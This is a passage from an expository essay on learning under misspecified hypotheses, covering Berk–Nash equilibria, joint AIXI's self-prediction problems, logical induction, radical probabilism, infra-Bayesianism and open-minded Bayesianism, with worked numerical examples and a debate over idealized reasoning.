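where *z* is 1 if the next price is low and 0 if it is high. They extend Berk's theorem to show that the posterior eventually concentrates on hypotheses that fit almost as well as possible given the past shares of the actions. The current share therefore largely determines the next price. Each new price also changes the share less than the last one did, so a smooth curve can approximate its long-run movement. When the low price's share is below 35/36, the best-fitting hypotheses favor the low price and the share rises. Above 35/36, they favor the high price and it falls. The seller keeps switching prices, but the share settles.

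Esponda and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that if the shares of the actions converge, their limit is an equilibrium in a somewhat broader sense that allows an agent to take different actions under different beliefs. For agents with two actions, *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) proves, also under some assumptions, that the shares converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But Esponda and colleagues also construct cases in which even the shares never converge.

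The seller's mistake loses little revenue, since the equilibrium average is 66.7 instead of 68. Another example by Esponda and Pouzo shows a larger and more systematic error. An instructor praises or criticizes students after one test and then sees their results on a second. The two results are independent, but the instructor believes that the second equals the first plus an effect of the feedback. By chance, students who did badly on the first test tend to improve and those who did well tend to get worse, so the instructor concludes that criticism helps and praise harms.

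Honest feedback would mean criticizing the half of students who are below average. Dishonest feedback harms the instructor's reputation in proportion to how far the student is from average. If the harm is twice the distance, the instructor criticizes about 81% of students. The instructor already sees the results of both actions all the time, so trying each more often would not correct the belief.

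AIXI's hypothesis class contains the correct demand curve and the hypothesis that feedback has no effect, so AIXI eventually corrects these two errors if it keeps taking both actions.

### Agents that predict their own actions

The seller and the instructor treat their own actions as choices, but an agent that is part of its world may have to predict its own actions along with everything else. Joint AIXI, for example, uses *M* to predict both. Wyeth and Hutter call its situation unrealizable, because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses generate.

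In the environment that copies each action back to the agent, the copied bit is also the reward, so action 1 earns 1 and action 0 earns 0. A short program that is given the action predicts every reward with certainty. Yet on the sequence of actions that an adversary chose, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the rewards so far, given the actions, tends to zero, so its total log loss on the rewards grows without limit. Joint AIXI therefore lacks ordinary AIXI's loss bound for the rewards alone.

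The difference arises because joint AIXI increases the weight of hypotheses that predict the agent's actions well, even if they predict the consequences of those actions badly. This is the same mistake as treating one's own action as evidence about a hidden cause, and it can also distort how an agent evaluates actions it does not expect to take.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this second problem with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the probability of any result given that it takes the $10 is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Now suppose the agent has two hypotheses. The first predicts with certainty that it takes the $5. The second gives a 1% chance that it takes the $10 and predicts that the $10 bill is worthless. When the agent evaluates the $10 by conditioning on taking it, it eliminates the first hypothesis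 and puts all the weight on the second. It therefore expects nothing from the $10 and takes the $5. The first hypothesis's prediction was correct, and the error can repeat forever, however small the second hypothesis's weight becomes.

Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that searches for formal proofs about what each choice would earn can make the same mistake. With enough time, it finds a valid proof that taking the $10 would earn nothing, so it takes the $5. The proven statement is true only because the agent does not take the $10, since in logic a false premise implies anything. More time to think does not help, because the proof is correct.

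Conditioning on *M* never requires dividing by zero, because *M* gives every finite history a positive probability. But after an unexpected action, joint AIXI's forecast depends mainly on the programs that gave this action a relatively high probability. Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture that avoids this dependence by leaving the agent's actions out of the update, as Ortega's rule does. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives the observations and rewards at least as much probability as ordinary AIXI's mixture does, so the loss bound for rewards holds again.

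Wyeth and Hutter also discuss Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment and plans only one step ahead. Its guarantees require an optimal policy to be among the policies it considers possible. Reflective oracles can satisfy this condition, but the condition is another realizability assumption, this time about the agent itself.

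## Learning rules that do not need a true hypothesis

SafeBayes, bagged and coarsened posteriors, and randomized calibration each fix one or two failures of Bayesian learning. Three other proposals are more general. Logical induction replaces Bayes' rule with a market, infra-Bayesianism allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world, and open-minded Bayesianism adds hypotheses while the agent learns.

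### Beliefs as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. A real reasoner is unsure whether a distant digit of π is a 7 until it has done the calculation. An ordinary Bayesian cannot have this uncertainty, because the laws of probability require certainty about everything that follows from what one knows.

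The algorithm treats each probability as a price. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 30% means anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. A slow process of deduction publishes theorems as it proves them. A trader is a strategy that places orders each day after seeing the prices so far. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if, over time, these values never fall below some fixed limit but rise without limit.

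For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks a limited sum until the proof appears, and from then on gains 50 cents a day. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its orders for day *n* grows at most like a power of *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

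Traders' orders must change gradually with the price. Otherwise, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents would have no stable price, because traders would buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more. If a trader's orders change gradually from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which the trader does neither.

### Traders that force convergence and calibration

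One kind of trader buys low and sells high, like the gambler in the martingale argument, and so forces the price of every sentence to settle. Suppose a price keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. The trader starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents and holds a full share by the time it reaches 40. It starts selling above 55 cents and finishes by 60. It earns at least 10 cents on each full swing and is never down by more than 50 cents, so it would exploit the market if the swings went on forever. The limit of one share is essential, because a trader that bought 10 shares in one swing, 100 in the next and 1,000 after that would risk ever larger losses.

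A logical inductor's prices converge even without a true hypothesis, because its definition rules out unlimited profits of this kind. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability.

Another trader punishes poor calibration. Suppose the market prices a series of sentences at 30 cents, and 60% of them turn out to be true. A trader that buys them gains 30 cents per share on average. To limit its risk, it never holds more than one share in total whose outcome is still open. In general, let *p*ᵢ be the price of the *i*-th sentence on day *i*, let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and let *s*ᵢ be a weight between 0 and 1 that selects sentences for the test. The average error is

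$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n}s_i\,(p_i-y_i)}{\sum_{i\le n}s_i}$$

If the deductive process eventually settles every sentence and the weights have an infinite sum, this average either converges to zero or keeps returning arbitrarily close to it. The weights may depend on past and present prices, but they must vary continuously with those prices and be efficiently computable. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains that, wherever the frequency of true sentences converges, no efficient method can find a bias in the prices.

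When the frequency does not converge, a good forecaster may look badly calibrated most of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block repeats a single claim, that a certain digit of π is even, and the digit is too far along to compute in time. A probability of 50% is reasonable for each sentence. But if the first three blocks are false and the fourth is true, 90% of the sentences so far are true, and a false fifth block would reduce this to about 9%.

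The exception does not apply when feedback is prompt enough that an efficient computation can settle each selected sentence before the market must price the next. The average error then converges to zero even if the frequency of true sentences does not converge. Critch's (2016) slides, which share the title *Logical Induction* with the paper, likewise suggest that avoiding exploitation requires calibration only on bets that are settled quickly enough.

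These theorems do not contradict Oakes's proof that no prior guarantees calibration. The opponent in his proof reacts to whether a forecast is just above or just below 50%, while the weights in logical induction's tests cannot change abruptly at that point. Randomized calibration instead adds randomness to the forecasts.

### Averages, hidden variables and cost

A logical inductor also estimates quantities between 0 and 1. With precision *k*, its estimate of *X* is

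$$\mathbf{E}_k[X]=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac1k\,P\!\left(X>\frac ik\right)$$

The precision rises by one each day. The estimates converge, and with prompt feedback their average error tends to zero. For a machine that pays *V* dollars or nothing, the agent would estimate the payout divided by *V*. Its estimate would not stay at a tenth of the true mean forever, as that of the Bayesian with two wrong hypotheses does. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and if *V* is $1 million, an error of 0.001 on this scale is still $1,000.

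Hidden variables remain a problem. The price of a sentence about the temperature in a simulated room converges, but if neither proof nor observation can decide the sentence, no trader ever receives a payout on it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of such a sentence is strictly between 0 and 1, but not that it is close to any correct value.

As computation grows without limit, a logical inductor's probabilities converge to a fixed distribution that dominates *M*, so this distribution has a loss bound against *M* and therefore against every computable predictor. But if an agent updated it by Bayes' rule, Oakes's opponent could make its forecasts fail, as with any other prior. The calibration theorems apply instead to the market's prices, which change as the market does more computation.

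Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, does not select which questions to spend computation on, and may take extremely long to reach good prices. No program can compute a bound on that time in general. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and level of accuracy, a day after which the price must be that close to $1 if the sentence is provable. We could then search for a proof while checking whether the price had missed any of these deadlines. The search would eventually find a proof of any provable sentence, and the price of any unprovable sentence would miss a deadline because its limit is below $1. This procedure would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do in a theory as rich as arithmetic.

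### Radical probabilism

Demski connects logical induction with radical probabilism, a view that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey began to develop in the 1950s. Jeffrey denied that a rational change of mind must start from something learned with certainty. Someone who sees a cloth in dim light may become only 80% sure that it is red. If *A* is the claim that the cloth is red and *c* is its new probability, Jeffrey's rule gives any other claim *B* the probability

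$$P_{\text{new}}(B)=c\,P(B\mid A)+(1-c)\,P(B\mid\neg A)$$

Suppose a red cloth belongs to Anna with a probability of 90% and any other cloth with a probability of 20%. If the cloth is now red with a probability of *c* = 80%, it is hers with a probability of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. Bayes' rule is the special case *c* = 1, in which the colour is certain.

Jeffrey's rule leaves the 90% and the 20% unchanged, but Jeffrey did not consider even this compulsory. A well-known argument for Bayes' rule is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks it a series of bets certain to lose that person money overall. The argument assumes that the bookmaker knows in advance how the person will revise their beliefs, but someone who reaches a new view by thinking longer often could not have predicted it. Demski values the theory because a computation can change an agent's probabilities without any new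 observation.

Radical probabilism still requires today's probability for a claim to equal the expected value of tomorrow's. Otherwise, a bookmaker could profit by trading bets on the claim against bets on the agent's future probability. Demski also requires convergence and calibration, but his bookmaker may have to risk money to exploit an agent that violates them. If events happen 90% of the time when the agent assigns them 80%, someone who bets on them at the agent's odds will probably profit, but not with certainty. Under logical induction, this counts as exploitation, but the traditional argument requires a guaranteed profit.

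A reader on the Alignment Forum objected that the proofs of convergence and calibration therefore depend on logical induction, unless they assume that the agent would know it was failing, in which case an orthodox Bayesian might do just as well. The reader also asked how a generalization of Bayesianism could guarantee more than Bayesianism does. Demski conceded the inconsistency and called radical probabilism "mostly a generalization". He mentioned other proofs of convergence but had not studied them in detail.

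The reader also doubted that the betting argument contributed anything, because one must know what an agent can realistically compute before deciding which bookmakers to allow. Demski answered that the criterion came before the algorithm and explains why one algorithm has so many good properties. This is a good defense of the criterion, but it is also a concession that dropping Bayes' rule does not by itself repair anything, since the guarantees come from a specific market and a specific class of traders.

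### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in a series of posts in 2020. A hypothesis is a set of environments instead of a single one. It fixes some properties of the world and permits anything consistent with them. The set is convex, meaning that it also contains every random mixture of its members. An agent with prior weights *w*(*H*) over such sets chooses its policy by

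$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_H w(H)\,\min_{\mu\in H}V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

It judges each policy by the worst environment that each hypothesis permits.

Suppose every odd-numbered bit in a sequence is 0 and the even-numbered bits are arbitrary. Before each bit, the agent may bet $1 at even odds or stay out. A hypothesis that predicts only the odd-numbered bits guarantees the agent a profit of $1 on each of them. The agent stays out on even-numbered bits because every bet on them could lose. After 1,000 bits, it has won $500, however the even-numbered bits were chosen.

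A Bayesian hypothesis must also give probabilities for the even bits. If it gives each of them a 60% chance of being 1, the agent bets on 1 every time. If all the even bits are 0, the agent loses $500 on them and has nothing left. Even the universal class does not remove every such problem. For example, joint AIXI fails to predict copies of its own actions.

The agent can also learn which partial hypothesis is right. Suppose it has 1,024 hypotheses, one of which is correct, and each predicts all the odd bits and none of the even ones. At each odd bit, the agent bets with the majority of the hypotheses that have made no mistakes. Every lost bet eliminates at least half of those remaining, so the agent loses at most 10 bets. After 1,000 bits it comes out at least $480 ahead, compared with the $500 guaranteed by knowing the correct hypothesis from the start. The shortfall never exceeds $20,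 even over a million bits.

Infra-Bayesian regret bounds have this form. They compare the agent's reward with the highest reward it could guarantee under the correct hypothesis, not with the best possible reward in the actual environment. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy study models that assign a convex set of outcome distributions to each decision. At every step, an adversary may choose a distribution from this set in response to the history. Their upper and lower bounds do not match exactly, but they determine which classes of models allow regret to grow no faster than the number of steps raised to some power below one. The bounds do not cover how much computation the learning takes.

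Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to prediction. The learner may name several possible labels, and its answer is correct if it includes the actual label and none that the true hypothesis rules out. In the example with bits, the right answer is "0" at odd positions and "0 or 1" at even ones. Naming both every time would be a mistake at every odd position, even though the answer would always include the actual bit. Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable number of mistakes in *N* rounds is constant, proportional to the square root of *N*, or proportional to *N*, depending on the hypothesis class.

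An agent that judges its choices by the worst case can also have a reason to randomize. AIXI gets no reward in the environment that rewards the button AIXI would not press. Suppose an agent's hypothesis is only that one of the two buttons is rewarded at each step, and that which one it is does not depend on the agent's coin flip at that step. Any predictable choice then guarantees only 0, while flipping a coin guarantees an average reward of 1/2.

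The guarantee is only as strong as the worst case that the hypothesis allows. In the example of the seller who can charge 2 or 10, the hypothesis that sales lie between 30 and 38 units at the low price and between 0 and 5 at the high one is true. It guarantees a revenue of 60 at the low price, so the seller charges 2 and has no reason to switch. If the hypothesis allowed zero sales at either price, it would still be true, but neither price would guarantee any revenue, and the hypothesis would no longer help the seller choose. Infra-Bayesianism therefore weakens realizability without removing it, because some hypothesis must still be true and exclude enough to be useful. Its learning guarantees also need conditions that exclude irreversible mistakes, as guarantees for ordinary agents do.

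### Adding hypotheses while learning

An agent could also start with a small class and enlarge it when someone thinks of a better hypothesis. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn develop this idea, which they call open-minded Bayesianism, in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016). The agent reserves some prior weight for a catch-all, the claim that none of its present hypotheses is true. A new hypothesis takes its prior weight from this reserve, and the agent then computes the hypothesis's posterior as if it had been in the class from the start.

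This works well for the agent with two biased coins. Suppose that after 520 heads in 1,000 tosses, someone proposes that the coin is fair, and the agent gives this hypothesis a prior weight of 1/1024. The new hypothesis starts 10 bits behind the old mixture because of its prior but fits the data almost 19 bits better, so its posterior weight is about 99.8%.

*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, by Tom Sterkenburg and Rianne de Heide, proves that the proposal does not preserve the usual guarantee of convergence to the truth. For example, suppose a fair coin is tossed repeatedly and the true hypothesis is already in the class. After every toss, someone proposes a hypothesis that reproduces all past tosses exactly and predicts heads next with certainty. After 100 tosses, the new hypothesis has a likelihood 100 bits higher than the true one, and a prior weight of 1/10,000 offsets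 only about 13 of those bits. The new hypothesis therefore gets nearly all the weight, and when a tail refutes it, another one takes its place.

Sterkenburg and de Heide offer a "forward-looking" version that restores a form of the guarantee. It judges a new hypothesis only on data that arrive after its proposal. A version of the loss bound then holds too. Suppose the *k*-th newcomer receives a share 1/(*k*+1)² of the total weight, and the other hypotheses shrink in proportion. The shrinking costs the original hypotheses at most 1 bit altogether, because

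$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right)=\frac12$$

The tenth newcomer enters with a weight of 1/121, so from then on the agent's loss exceeds the newcomer's by at most about 7 bits. The disadvantage is that past success no longer counts. If the fair-coin hypothesis entered with a weight of 1/1024 after those 1,000 tosses, it would need about 340 more tosses on average to match the old mixture's weight.

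Unlike Dawid's coherent forecaster, an open-minded agent can look at its own record and add a corrected version of its forecasts as a new hypothesis. But the theory does not explain where good new hypotheses come from, and it guarantees convergence only after someone has proposed the true one.

The proposals address the five failures as follows, with open-minded Bayesianism in its forward-looking version:

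| Failure | Logical induction | Infra-Bayesianism | Open-minded Bayesianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights never settle | Every price converges | No guarantee; the bounds concern reward | Weights settle once the true hypothesis is added |
| Poor calibration | Average error vanishes with prompt feedback | No single probability for what is left open | Repaired by adding the truth; corrected forecasters can help |
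| Wrong means | Average error vanishes for bounded quantities with prompt feedback | Guarantees a minimum, not an accurate mean | Bounded means become accurate once the truth is added |
| Wrong hidden variables | Prices settle, but not necessarily on the truth | Can leave the variable open | Repaired only if the data identify the variable |
| Wrong causal structure | No guarantee without evidence from interventions | Can leave the direction open and choose a safe action | Repaired only if the data include suitable interventions |

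### Ideals that stand above the agents they judge

The commenter on MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* who doubted the use of such ideals also objected to logical induction. Let *S* be the set of strategies that an agent could carry out. The theory recommends a rule *R*, which consults every strategy in *S* and follows those that have done best. *R* is usually not in *S*. For Solomonoff induction, *S* contains computable predictors, but *R* is uncomputable. For logical induction, *S* contains traders that run in polynomial time, but *R* takes longer than that.

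Any practical model averaging already happens inside some member of *S*, and a real agent is one such member. The commenter compared *R* to the rule "consult all possible chess players, then weight their moves by past performance". A strong player often makes the moves this rule would select, but does not follow the rule even approximately, because the player consults nobody else.

The commenter who defended starting from an ideal and simplifying it compared the objection to rejecting fluid dynamics because all one needs is airplanes. One can simplify the problem of working out how a depth camera has moved, for instance, by assuming that two successive images differ only by a simple geometric transformation, which permits a fast method. If the result is wrong, one can look for the fault among the assumptions.

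Another reply gave the example of minimax search, which plays chess perfectly by examining every continuation to the end of the game. Nobody can run it in full, but searching a few moves ahead and estimating the value of each position is a decent practical method. The same commenter suggested that the more general a problem is, the more its solution has to resemble a search through all possibilities, so agents with broad abilities may need some bounded search of this kind.

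The objector answered that many different procedures approach the same ideal, and that the ideal does not explain which of them works well when cut short. For example, ten terms of the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … give 3.04, while ten terms of 3 + 4/(2·3·4) − 4/(4·5·6) + … give 3.1418. Both series converge to π, so the difference in accuracy must come from the series themselves. Similarly, the strength of a shortened chess search depends heavily on how well it estimates the value of unfinished positions, which full minimax never has to do.
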